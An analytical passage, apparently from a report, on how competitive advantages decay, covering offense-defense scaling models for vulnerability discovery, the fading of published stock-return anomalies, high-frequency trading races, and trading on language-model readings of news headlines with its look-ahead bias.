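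*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) applies Miconi's distinctions to simulated predator and prey robots. It compares four training methods, each run ten times, and estimates global progress by testing robots against opponents from separate runs. All four methods led to global progress in the long run, but only one produced steady progress. That method tested new versions of the robots against opponents they had not trained on and kept those that did better than existing robots.

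Even the champions had specific weaknesses. One generally effective predator spun harmlessly in place when a particular prey moved back and forth in front of it.

### When both sides invest more

So far the list of strategies has mattered more than the resources behind them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attacker and defender both spend more. Their main example is a search for zero-days, software vulnerabilities that the software's developers and users do not know about. A system has N vulnerabilities, and each side finds them at random, one per unit of effort, until none are left. If the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, the attacker can expect to end up with

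min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

usable vulnerabilities. This is the number the attacker finds, multiplied by the share the defender has missed. The table shows the result for a system with ten vulnerabilities.

| Defender's effort | Attacker makes the same effort | Attacker makes twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search for vulnerabilities, extra effort by both sides first helps the attacker, because they rarely find the same ones. It later helps the defender, who eventually finds them all. Even an attacker who outspends the defender two to one ends up with none left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where an attacking army can concentrate on a gap in a thin line until the defender has enough troops to fill it.

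Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern, though it could also arise in other ways. Two of them are that full coverage stops an attack and that the defender can achieve full coverage. In missile defence, full coverage is probably out of reach because interceptors interfere with one another. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target, going from ten missiles against ten interceptors to a hundred against a hundred raises the average number of hits from one to ten.

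Better AI tools for finding vulnerabilities act like increased effort by both attackers and defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect them to help attackers at first, all else being equal, and defenders later if the tools become good enough. Defenders also benefit if both sides' tools tend to find the same vulnerabilities.

A single-round model with a fixed stock of vulnerabilities leaves out the new ones that programmers keep adding. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models vulnerabilities that arrive continually and remain open until someone patches them. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if the rate at which attackers flock to a vulnerability is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover it and the defenders' spare patching rate, which is the patching rate minus the arrival rate. Discovering vulnerabilities faster therefore does not help a defender whose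 limit is patching.

This model also implies that equal improvements can favour the defender. Suppose a defender can patch ten vulnerabilities a week and six new ones arrive, leaving a spare rate of four. If AI doubles the patching rate, the spare rate rises to 14, which more than offsets a doubling of the attackers' speed. But the model holds the arrival rate fixed. If AI also doubles the rate at which programmers introduce vulnerabilities, the spare rate only doubles and the defender gains nothing on the attackers.

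In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), an attacker and a defender race to find a particular vulnerability. If the defender finds vulnerabilities three times as fast as the attacker, the attacker still finds it first 25% of the time. Doubling both speeds shortens the race but doesn't change the odds. Scale helped the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model because it could finish searching before the attack, which a defender in a continuous race cannot do.

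How much each side invests also depends on the other. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is useful only if companies pay for defence. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the attacker can use everything it finds if the defender makes no effort. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) adds that spending on defence gives attackers more reason to invest in AI, because there is more defence for their AI to undermine. In the model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, both sides accumulate capability, and an initial advantage for offence grows over time. Theory alone does not settle which side benefits as AI improves, because that depends partly on whether the defender can ever cover everything.

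### How attack and defence differ from trading

Crowding shrinks a trading edge towards zero, at which point traders have no reason to continue. An adapting opponent can push the payoff of a fixed strategy below zero, as in the model, where always playing rock earns −2. A trader who has lost an edge can also stop trading, but a bank always has a network to defend. Many defenders can adopt the same detector without using up its benefit, but this gives attackers more reason to look for a counter, because a single one would work against all those defenders.

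Attackers and defenders also try to hide their methods from each other, whereas traders can learn from a price without knowing who moved it or why, and academics publish many of the patterns. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) works out where to place sensors on a network when the attacker knows the defender's strategy, knows nothing about it, or knows only the probabilities.

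In the rock-paper-scissors model, a stronger player who always plays rock earns 1 on average against an opponent who knows nothing and guesses at random. Once the opponent finds out, the stronger player earns −2. If it chooses its moves at random instead, it earns 1 on average in both cases, even if the opponent knows the exact probabilities. A predictable strategy can therefore work as well as a random one, but only while it stays secret, and an attacker can learn something from each blocked attempt.

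### The cost of one failure

A trader with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 equal, independent bets has about a 98% chance of finishing ahead. Repetition helps because small gains and losses add up. It hurts a defender if a single breach can outweigh every success. A defence that stops 99% of independent attempts will be breached at least once in 100 attempts with probability

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

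To keep that probability below 5%, the defender would have to stop about 99.95% of attempts. Some defenders can tolerate individual failures. A shop that misses one fraudulent order loses the price of that order, so its gains and losses add up across orders, much as a trader's do across trades.

The 63% figure depends on the attempts being independent. An attacker who repeats a failed method gains little, while one who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

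Detection can also stop the attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and after each blocked attempt the defender has a 10% chance of identifying the attacker and can then shut it out permanently. The chance that the attacker ever gets in falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9%, even if it would otherwise have kept trying forever. Detection works less well when attackers can return under new identities. With ten identities, each initially undetected, the chance rises to 62%.

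A defender can also add a second layer. If two layers each stop 99% of attempts and fail independently, only one attempt in 10,000 gets through both, and the chance of a breach in 100 attempts falls to 1%. But if half the attempts that get past the first layer also get past the second, the chance is 39%. Two detectors trained on the same data may well miss the same attacks, so a second layer is worth more if it works differently from the first.

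*Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) argues that stopping every attack is neither realistic nor necessary, and that a defender should aim to limit the damage and recover quickly. The race model above also separates preventing a compromise from shortening it. If intruders get in once a year, cutting their average stay from 30 days to one reduces the time they have access from 8% of the year to 0.3%. Shorter stays help most when damage builds up over time, as with spying, and least when an intruder needs only a few minutes to copy a database.

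## Market records: trading edges after they are published

Trading firms keep their methods secret, so outsiders can rarely tell when rivals learned of an edge. Finance journals are an exception, because academics have published hundreds of patterns that predicted which shares would do well, and every paper is dated. If competition reduces these edges, as the economic models imply, trading on the patterns should earn less after the papers appear.

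Economists call these patterns predictors, or anomalies. For example, shares in companies that invest heavily have tended to do worse than others. To measure this, a researcher ranks companies by investment, buys shares in the 20% that invest least and sells short the 20% that invest most. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The strategy's return is the difference between the two groups' returns, so a general rise in share prices mostly cancels out.

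### Returns before and after publication

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) tested whether patterns that predict stock returns survive publication. They collected 97 predictors from 80 studies and followed each one through its original sample (27 years on average), the gap between the end of that sample and publication (almost five years), and the years after publication (13 years).

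McLean and Pontiff found that the predictors earned 0.58% a month in the original samples. Returns were 26% lower between the end of those samples and publication, and 58% lower after publication. At those rates, if a predictor originally earned 1% a month, a trader with $1 million in shares long and $1 million short would see monthly profit before costs fall from $10,000 to $7,400 and then to $4,200. The second drop is 32% of the original profit and 43% of the profit just before it.

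The standard errors on these percentages imply wide 95% ranges, roughly 0% to 52% for the gap before publication and 28% to 88% for the years after it. An earlier draft, McLean and Pontiff (2013), used 82 predictors and estimated the two declines at about 10% and 35%.

Returns also fell unevenly. They held up for the first year after the original sample ended, then were more than 0.2 percentage points a month lower than in the original sample until two years after publication. They were 0.41 and 0.43 points lower in the third and fourth years after publication, 0.21 lower in the fifth, and 0.34 lower on average after that. Each yearly figure is based on little data. Even so, returns with a constant half-life would approach zero, and these were still at about two-fifths of their original level more than five years after publication. The data end in 2013, so they can't show whether recent AI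 traders have sped up the decline.

### Three causes that look alike

A published edge can appear to shrink because it was never real, since researchers try many patterns, journals publish the ones that did well, and some of those were lucky. A real edge can shrink because rivals learned of it and traded it away, or because the market changed for some other reason, such as cheaper trading. All three produce the same decline in returns, but they imply different results elsewhere.

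| Where to look | If the edge was luck | If rivals learned it | If the market changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from before the original sample | Weak | Strong | Strong, if conditions were similar |
| The gap before publication | Falls at once | Falls little | No link to the end of the sample |
| Foreign markets that the researchers did not search | Weak from the start | Strong until traders use it there | Strong until those markets change |
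| Unpublished predictors in the same months | No change | Hold up | Fall too |

McLean and Pontiff separate luck from the effect of trading mainly by looking at returns in the gap between the end of the original sample and publication. Luck inflates returns only within the original sample, and most traders learn of a pattern only once it is published. If nobody had traded on the predictors during the gap, luck would account for the whole 26% decline. But some traders read drafts that academics circulate before publication, and others find the patterns themselves. Their trading also lowers returns during the gap, so luck explains at most 26 points of the total decline.

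That leaves at least 32 points attributable to traders who learned from the publications. If luck accounted for only 10 points, traders would account for 48. Both bounds assume that nothing else changed at the same time.

### Signs of rivals at work

Records of short selling suggest that some traders started trading on the predictors before publication. Short sellers had borrowed and sold slightly more of the stocks that a predictor marked as overpriced than of those it marked as underpriced. The difference was 0.14% of the companies' shares in the original samples, 0.31% between the end of those samples and publication, and 0.46% after publication. The increase shows that traders responded to the research, but not that every edge was genuine, because they might have mistaken a lucky pattern for a real one.

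After publication, predictors also began to move with other published predictors instead of unpublished ones. Before publication, a predictor's return tended to rise by 0.75 points when the average return of other unpublished predictors rose by one point, and it had almost no link to the returns of published ones. Afterward, the link to unpublished predictors fell to 0.07 and the link to published ones rose to 0.64. Luck would not produce this switch, but it makes sense if the same funds trade many published strategies and move money into or out of them at the same time.

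Edges were larger where they were expensive or risky to exploit. In thinly traded shares, traders lose more to the gap between buying and selling prices. Risk specific to one company also deters them, because a short seller who is right about the pattern can still lose heavily when that company announces good news. Traders who face these costs and risks stop before they have removed the whole mispricing.

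McLean and Pontiff scored each predictor from 0 to 1 by the average rank of its stocks on several such costs. After publication, a predictor whose stocks ranked 0.1 higher on company-specific risk earned about 0.2 percentage points a month more. The difference was about as large before publication, so there is little sign that risk slowed the decline of these edges. Of the five cost measures, only dollar trading volume had a clear link to the size of the drop, which was larger for predictors that used heavily traded stocks.

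### Was the edge ever real?

A better test for luck is to check the years before the original sample, when no trader could have learned of the pattern from the paper. *Anomalies across the globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2018) reports that Linnainmaa and Roberts ran this test on 36 US predictors based on company accounts. The average alpha was about 60% lower before and after the original sample periods than during them. Rivals can't explain the lower alpha in the earlier years, and Linnainmaa and Roberts attribute the decline to data mining, which means searching data until something looks good.

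In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) reached a more favourable view after studying 153 strategies. Average alpha fell by 47% after the original sample periods, from 0.49% to 0.26% a month. But 83% of the US strategies that were significant in the original studies had also made money in the years before those periods. For each extra percentage point of alpha in the original sample, a strategy earned on average 0.57 points more in the earlier data and 0.26 points more in the later data. If the original results were pure luck, both numbers would be about zero.

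Luck should also weaken the link about equally before and after the sample, so the lower number after the sample suggests that something else happened later. However, the two comparisons cover slightly different sets of strategies.

Jensen and colleagues also work out how much luck to expect in an honest result. A reader who starts out expecting no alpha should believe only part of what a study reports:

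share of measured alpha to expect later = 1 / (1 + σ² / (Tτ²))

Here T is the number of months of data, σ is the strategy's monthly volatility and τ is how widely true alphas vary between strategies. With 420 months, a σ of 2.9% and a τ of 0.41%, the share is about 0.9. A strategy that earned 1% a month should earn about 0.9% later, even if no rival copies it. Ordinary luck accounts for a decline of only about 10%, so most of the 47% decline must come from selective searching, competition or a changed market.

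Researchers also disagree about how many published predictors work at all. Hou, Xue and Zhang found that 35% produced a statistically significant return when they repeated the analysis, while Jensen and colleagues found that 82.4% held up. Using a longer data period, adding some strategies and building the portfolios differently raises the rate from 35% to 55.6%. Dropping strategies that the original studies had not found significant raises it to 61.3%, and the rest of the gap comes from testing alpha instead of the raw return. Jensen's coauthors Kelly and Pedersen also work for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that may use similar strategies. Neither rate measures how much of an edge survives publication, since a strategy can lose half its alpha and still count as a success.

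Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, asked whether academic judgement helps to pick trading edges that last. They generated 29,000 ratios from company accounts without using any theory, and selected those whose average return was more than twice its standard error. They matched these to 200 published predictors over the same sample periods. After those periods, the published predictors kept 53% of their returns and the generated ratios kept 51%.

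This result suggests that the returns were not due to luck alone, which would have left nothing in either group. But if unpublished ratios faded as much as published predictors, publication may not have caused the fading. Still, the two groups share themes, such as investment and the issue of new shares, so traders could have found the unpublished ratios through related papers or by running a similar search.

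Chen and colleagues took the 20 strongest groups of ratios in data from 1963 to 1980. The returns of these groups did not decline on average between 1981 and 2004, and then fell to 40% of the original level. If the original returns had been due to luck, they would have fallen from 1981, so the timing counts against luck as the explanation.

Some returns might be payment for bearing risk. Publicity should not remove those returns, because investors who learn of a risk still want to be paid for taking it. The original papers attributed 18% of the predictors to risk and 59% to mispricing. The risk-based predictors also faded, and if anything did worse than comparable mechanical ratios.

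Luck probably played a part in some cases. Strategies have tended to lose more of their edge after publication if their original profits depended on a few extreme observations or if their formulas were more complicated. These warning signs predict the loss better than measures of how easily a rival could trade the strategy. The publication date predicts it better still, but could reflect either luck or copying. Later researchers had fewer obvious patterns left to find, so more of their results may have been luck, and later traders may have copied new strategies faster.

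### Why the decline is mostly American

Jacobs and Müller tested 241 predictors in 39 stock markets between 1980 and 2015. In the United States, returns fell from 0.74% a month in the original sample periods to 0.47% between the end of those periods and publication, and to 0.29% after publication. In the other 38 markets, monthly returns were 0.37% to 0.48% in the original sample periods and 0.42% to 0.56% after publication, depending on how the markets are grouped. None of these 38 markets had a reliable decline.

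Foreign returns after the sample period are strong evidence against luck as the main cause. Most of the original researchers had searched only US data, so these returns are a fresh test. They were about two-thirds as large as the original US returns, whereas lucky patterns should have earned roughly nothing.

Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to investing across borders kept traders from exploiting the patterns abroad. They checked this by looking only at large companies and at predictors that had been similarly profitable in the United States and abroad. With equally weighted stocks, the estimated decline was 25% to 38% abroad and 76% to 82% in the United States. But across all their matched comparisons, only three of the twelve foreign estimates were statistically reliable. They did not observe who was trading, so they inferred the effect of the barriers from the returns.

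The US market also changed in ways unrelated to academic publication. In 2001 its exchanges finished switching from prices in fractions of a dollar to prices in cents, which made many shares cheaper to trade. *Have Capital Market Anomalies Attenuated in the Recent Era of High Liquidity* (2014) found that average returns on prominent anomalies roughly halved after this switch. *What Drives Anomaly Decay?* (Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found that anomalies decay mainly around lasting increases in liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. A later version of the paper, summarised in LeCompte's *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade*, found that such increases are associated with 61% of the decay in 204 anomalies, and that publication has a smaller role.

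The median predictor in McLean and Pontiff's study was published in 2001, so the years after publication largely coincide with the years when trading was cheap. McLean and Pontiff therefore compare published and unpublished predictors in the same month, which removes any change that affects all predictors equally. With this adjustment, returns after publication are still 53% below their original level, but the decline between the end of the original sample and publication rises from 26% to 31%. That leaves about 23 percentage points attributable to publication, instead of 32. Publication probably lowers returns, but by less than the headline 32 points.

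Cheaper trading is not a full explanation either. Auer and Rottmann repeated the liquidity analysis across many countries. Quantpedia's *Does High Market Liquidity Cause Vanishing Equity Anomaly Returns?* quotes their conclusion that anomaly returns did not reliably fall as liquidity rose, either in the United States or in most other markets.

Public knowledge of an edge and lower trading costs may work together to eliminate it. Suppose traders know of an edge worth 0.3% a month, but trading on it costs 0.4%. They leave it alone until the cost drops to 0.1%, and then compete it away. The edge disappears only because traders both know about it and can afford to use it, so it makes little sense to attribute a share of the decline to each cause. To measure either effect separately, a study would need trading costs to fall for some stocks but not others while the same predictors were public knowledge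 for both groups.

### What a surviving edge is worth

A strategy's measured returns can be highest while its edge is disappearing. Suppose a group of shares pays $8 a year indefinitely. A fair return for their risk is 6%, but they trade at $100, so buyers earn 8%, an alpha of 2%. When other traders notice, they bid the price up to $133, where $8 is a return of 6%. Existing owners gain 33%, and new buyers earn no alpha. A researcher who averages returns over ten years that include the rise will estimate an alpha of about 5% a year and may expect it to continue.

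In *Understanding Alpha Decay* (2022), Julien Pénasse estimates that researchers who overlook this effect mismeasure alpha by about 1.4% a year for the most commonly studied anomalies. Returns are especially likely to be misleading when a strategy is newly popular. For example, University of Luxembourg's *Understanding Alpha Decay with Prof. Julien Pénasse* (2022) says that early returns may be artificially high for funds that choose companies on environmental and social grounds. The same effect could be one reason McLean and Pontiff saw no decline in the first year after the original samples.

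Even an alpha that survives publication can be hard to earn. An investor must split money between the strategy and an index of the whole market, and standard estimates of alpha assume the best possible split, which depends on future returns. Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, set the split for each of 177 anomalies using only data from before publication. The average alpha after publication was then close to zero, compared with a clearly positive alpha when the split was chosen with hindsight. Allowing for the expected decline in alpha made little difference.

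Investors who combine many anomalies can do better, because methods that discount uncertain estimates help them choose how much weight to give each one. But discounting also makes them trade cautiously. In Gonçalves and colleagues' model, the anomalies persist even when every investor trades this way. An edge can therefore remain in market records for years even when rivals have noticed it.

Trading costs take much of what is left. In *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, Chen and Velikov estimate that the average expected return across 204 anomalies is 0.04% a month after accounting for trading costs, publication and modern trading technology. That is $400 a month on $1 million held long and $1 million sold short. They estimate at most 0.10% a month for the strongest anomalies.

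## Market records: firms that stay ahead while their strategies decay

A published trading pattern does not belong to any one firm, so its decay does not show whether any firm lost its lead. Researchers have to follow individual firms as they adopt and abandon strategies. Trading firms rarely volunteer these records, but regulators and exchanges can see who made each trade. Some of the best evidence comes from high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within thousandths or millionths of a second.

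### An opportunity that got shorter but not smaller

Traders in Chicago buy and sell futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Traders in New York buy and sell shares in a fund that tracks the same index. When the price jumps in one city, the price in the other is briefly out of date. A fast trader can then buy the cheaper of the two, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference, which is a form of arbitrage.

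Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied this pair of prices from 2005 to 2011. According to a Richmond Fed summary, the median duration of an arbitrage opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds to 7 over that period, but the median profitability did not fall. Budish and colleagues valued this one trade at about $75 million a year.

Competition did not shrink the profit, because the size of the price gap depends on the news and being faster only affects who gets it. If news makes the fund's shares worth five cents more, the first buyer gains five cents a share whether it buys after 97 milliseconds or after 7.

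Equal technology doesn't remove the profit either. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) sets out the model behind the study, in which N equally fast firms see the news at once. One of them has an outdated offer on the exchange and tries to cancel it, while the others try to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the cancellation arrives too late with probability (N − 1)/N, or 80% with five firms.

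Firms that make offers cover these losses by charging investors a wider gap between buying and selling prices. In this model, new firms keep joining the race until total spending on speed equals the profit available from being faster. The edge lasts indefinitely, but no firm earns anything from it after costs. In 2010, for example, Spread Networks invested $300 million in a cable that cut the round trip between New York and Chicago from 16 milliseconds to 13, and faster links soon made it obsolete.

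### Who wins the races

Ordinary market data include only the orders that succeed, so researchers can't see who else tried. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including the failed attempts. Firms raced to trade shares in each of the 100 largest companies an average of 537 times a day. The winner most often beat the next firm by five to ten millionths of a second, and the average prize was about £2. These races made up about 22% of trading volume in those shares, and the researchers estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

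Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins, but also for 87% of the losses. They stood out because they entered so many races, and there is no sign that they won an unusual share of them. Chance also played some part, because small random delays inside the exchange's computers let a message that arrived slightly later win in about 4% of races. The data show that a few firms dominate, but cover only nine weeks, too short a period to tell how long they have done so.

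### Being faster than the others

*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) covers a longer period, following 16 high-frequency firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. Sweden's financial regulator provided data that identified the firms behind each trade. The researchers measured a firm's speed by how soon it made a new trade after someone accepted one of its standing offers, using the fastest 0.1% of these reactions. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 millionths of a second in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, roughly halving every year and a half.

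Revenue depended on how a firm's speed ranked against its rivals'. After adjustment for differences in how the firms traded, those outside the five fastest took in about 10,900 kronor a day, those ranked second to fifth about 26,300, and the fastest about 51,000 (roughly $6,500). Once Baron and colleagues accounted for rank, a firm's absolute speed made no reliable difference. The fastest firms took in more because they reached more of the opportunities. They did not earn reliably more per krona traded.

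Better firms might simply also be faster, so Baron and colleagues looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered a quicker connection. Three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down. Revenue rose more for the firms that moved up, but seven cases are only suggestive evidence.

Firms that were ahead one month tended to stay ahead the next. A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above the group's average in one month was typically 0.63 standard deviations above it in the next. From one day to the next, the figure was only 0.24. If a firm's lead faded at that daily rate, a good month would predict almost nothing about the following month. If firms differed permanently and the rest was daily luck, the monthly figure would be about 0.87. The actual figure lies between these two results but is closer to the second, which suggests that differences between firms last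 well beyond a month but are not permanent.

The industry's revenue also did not shrink as everyone got faster. Revenue per krona traded fell, but firms traded more, and average revenue per firm stayed roughly level for five years. In their first month of trading a particular stock, newcomers earned less from it than established firms did and were 1.4 percentage points more likely to abandon it on any given day. Over 21 trading days, that adds up to about a one-in-four chance of abandoning the stock.

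The free-entry model therefore seems wrong about the firms, even if it is right about the opportunity. Baron and colleagues measured revenue rather than profit, but the public accounts of five high-frequency firms show trading profits of 27% to 65% of revenue. The sample also leaves out nine firms that traded too little, so it may understate how often firms fail, but the leading firms did keep their leads through several generations of technology.

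### Hedge funds

When high-frequency firms compete, the winner is unusually clear. Hedge funds, which invest for institutions and wealthy people, use a much wider range of strategies, and their results are harder to interpret. Some own assets that seldom trade, so they may record a gain gradually over several months and appear to have a winning streak. Funds that do badly may also stop reporting their results, which makes hedge funds as a group look more successful.

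Jagannathan, Malakhov and Novikov (2006), in *Do Hot Hands Exist Among Hedge Fund Managers?*, adjusted for both problems and compared each fund with others of the same style. They found that superior funds tended to remain superior, while inferior funds showed little persistence. One might expect this pattern if a few managers have real skill and poor results are mostly bad luck, or if investors withdraw from bad funds before they can do badly again.

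The pattern has weakened for investors. Bollen, Joenväärä and Kauppila (2024), in *Decreasing Returns to Scale has Eroded Hedge Fund Performance Persistence*, repeated two earlier studies and found that top funds' performance still persists in recent data. But the persistence that investors could have used with the information available at the time is substantially weaker and appears with only one of the methods for picking funds. They attribute the decline to trades becoming less profitable as a fund grows, which is also the explanation in Berk and Green's model.

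Studies of whether hedge funds keep outperforming usually follow them for one to three years. That is long enough to rule out some kinds of luck, but a fund could also outperform for that long with a single, slowly fading strategy. We can't tell from returns alone whether a manager found new edges or kept using an old one.

### The Medallion fund

The usual example of a trading lead that has lasted much longer is Medallion, a fund that the US firm Renaissance Technologies has run since 1988, mostly for its own staff. Its reported returns have been far above the market's for decades.

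Luck is a poor explanation for a record as long as Medallion's. If 10,000 funds each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about ten would do so for ten years running. The chance that any of them would do so for 25 years is about 1 in 3,400. But people discuss Medallion because it survived, and its success does not show how many equally capable firms fell behind.

Renaissance also caps the fund's size, which makes its skill easier to see. In the earlier example of Berk and Green's model, a manager with a 5% edge attracts outside money until the fund reaches $400 million and investors earn nothing extra. If the same manager invests only the staff's money, the most profitable size is $250 million. The fund can then beat the market by 2.5%, or $6.25 million, every year for as long as the edge lasts, though it could not earn the same percentage on a larger sum.

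Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former co-head of Renaissance, on quantitative investing: "We're right 50.75 percent of the time". As with the earlier example of 10,000 bets at 51%, an edge that small becomes reliable only through repetition. Virtu, a high-frequency firm whose chief executive put its share of profitable trades at 51% to 52%, reported only one losing day in 1,238. A firm with a 51.5% success rate would need about 11,000 independent trades a day to produce such a record. An edge this small is also hard for a rival to notice, because a thousand trades would look much like coin flips.

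Renaissance's Medallion fund shows that a trading lead can last for decades. The firm keeps its methods secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Medallion has replaced its strategies many times or relied on a few that nobody copied.

### Language models reading the news

Language models are a newer source of trading edges, and rivals can buy access to many of the same models. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, revised October 2025), Lopez-Lira and Tang tested whether trading on such a model's reading of headlines could be profitable. They gave OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 US companies and asked whether each was good, bad or uncertain for the company's share price in the short term. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended in September 2021.

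For example, one headline reported that the insurer Cigna had called off its pursuit of a rival, Humana. A commercial scoring tool rated this as good for Humana, but GPT-4 rated it as bad because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance of a takeover at a high price.

Each day, Lopez-Lira and Tang's simulated strategy bought shares with good news and sold short those with bad news. If it could have traded before overnight headlines came out, it would have made money on 93% of days. Trading at the next market opening, it made money on 58% of days and returned an average of 0.34% a day before costs. Most of that return came from shorting shares with bad news. When GPT-4's rating of the news changed from bad to good, the next day's return was about 0.17 percentage points higher for larger companies and 0.98 points higher for small ones.

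The Sharpe ratio, a common way to compare strategies, is the average return above a safe interest rate divided by how much returns vary. Over the whole period, GPT-4 had a yearly ratio of 2.97, compared with 1.66 for its predecessor GPT-3.5 and 0.97 for Meta's largest Llama 2 model. Much older and smaller models such as GPT-2 lost money. A more capable model gave its user an edge, at least against the traders of the time.

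Much of the edge was unavailable to ordinary investors. The strategy replaced almost all of its positions every day. If buying and then selling a share costs 0.2% in total, trading would cost about 0.38% a day, more than the strategy earned.

### Why the returns fell

The strategy did worse each year. The table shows its Sharpe ratio for overnight news, with rough 95% ranges based on the length of each period and the assumption that daily returns are independent.

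| Period | Sharpe ratio | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.6 to 10.5 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.7 to 5.6 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 0.4 to 4.3 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 | −1.8 to 4.3 |

Neighbouring periods could easily differ by chance. A straight line fitted to all four, with longer periods given more weight, falls by about 1.8 a year (standard error about 0.8), so the decline is probably real but its size is uncertain. If the ratio fell at a constant percentage rate, its half-life would be about a year using the first and last periods, or 18 months using only 2022 and 2023. The 18-month figure matches the half-life that Meng and Chen assumed, but the ranges are too wide for the match to mean much.

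Lopez-Lira and Tang see the decline as suggestive evidence that traders adopted language models and made prices respond faster to news, though they acknowledge that changing market conditions could also have contributed. The timing only partly fits their explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so most of the fall from 6.54 to 3.68 came before traders could have used either. Some funds were already using generative AI in 2022, but the earlier models were much weaker in Lopez-Lira and Tang's tests. Adoption better explains the later part of the fall, when the figures are lower and harder to tell apart.

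The study also used the same version of GPT-4 throughout, so it measured how one fixed strategy performed over time. A fund that replaced its model every year might have kept its lead. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's theory, a model has to exceed some level of ability to make a profit, and that level rises as other traders get better at reading the news. An older model could fall below that level while a newer one stayed above it.

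Testing a newer model on the same headlines might not reliably show whether its returns fell too, because its training data may include what happened next.

### Edges that never existed

A language model's training data may include many articles from 2023 explaining why the chipmaker Nvidia's shares rose that year. If a researcher asks the model to trade Nvidia shares as though it were early 2023, the model can do well by using information from those articles. Researchers call this look-ahead bias, or leakage.

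In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Michael Sury, who teaches finance at the University of Texas at Austin, describes a 2025 paper called *Profit Mirage*. The paper tested trading agents built on language models, using periods from before and after their training cutoff. After the cutoff, the best agents lost at least half their performance, and many earned nothing. A group of Sury's students tested a strategy that had predicted Nvidia's 2023 rise almost perfectly, and it also failed just past its model's training cutoff.

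This leakage can look like a real edge decaying. Suppose a model has no forecasting ability but has memorized whether a share rose or fell in 20% of past cases and guesses at random in the rest. It will be right 60% of the time on old data and 50% on new data. Someone who did not know about the leakage might conclude that competitors had caught up.

Testing two models with different training cutoffs can help distinguish leakage from competition as the cause of a decline. Leakage should make each model's results drop at its own cutoff, while competition should make both models' results worsen over the same months. Lopez-Lira and Tang made a related check by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 over time. GPT-4 did better in the later part of their sample, whereas they would expect the opposite if it had been remembering the early part. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain the decline they found.

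Researchers can also hide the names and dates. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o twelve weeks of past returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank their returns for the next week, repeating this in 1,283 contests. The model expected stocks that had recently done well to keep doing well, but they tended to fall back, so its rankings were slightly worse than random. This does not contradict the results from news headlines, since GPT-4o had only numbers to work with, but it shows that a model may add little when it can neither read the news nor remember the outcome.

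### Funds that adopted early

Backtests do not show whether real funds gained from adopting generative AI early. Lopez-Lira and Tang cite a 2024 study by Sheng and colleagues that found that adoption rose sharply among hedge funds and other asset managers in 2022. Adoption figures do not show whether the early adopters did better, and simply comparing returns would not be enough, because the early adopters may already have been better funds. To show a lasting gain, a study would have to compare each fund with its own earlier record and keep following it after its rivals had bought similar tools.

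How funds use the models suggests where a gain might come from. According to Sury, the investment firm Man Group has a system that drafts reasons for trades and flags oddities in data. D.E. Shaw lets its trading desks build their own tools under central rules, and Bridgewater requires a portfolio manager to approve any trade its system suggests. He argues that these firms use language models to speed up research and leave the decisions to people. If so, AI helps them find new edges sooner, and the decay of any single AI-generated signal matters less to them than it would to a fund that relied on one.

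### What a lasting lead depends on

The value of finding edges faster can be put in numbers. If a firm finds n new signals a month, all equally strong at first, and each has a half-life of h months, its total edge settles at

n × h / ln 2

If signals have a half-life of 18 months, a firm that finds four a month has a total edge worth about 104 fresh signals, and a rival that finds two a month has about 52. If the half-life drops to nine months, the totals fall to 52 and 26. The leader still has twice its rival's edge, but if it stops finding signals, it drops to the rival's level in nine months instead of 18. Faster decay therefore makes the lead depend more on the current pace of research. If AI doubles both firms' pace and cuts the half-life from 18 months to nine, their totals stay at about 104 and 52.

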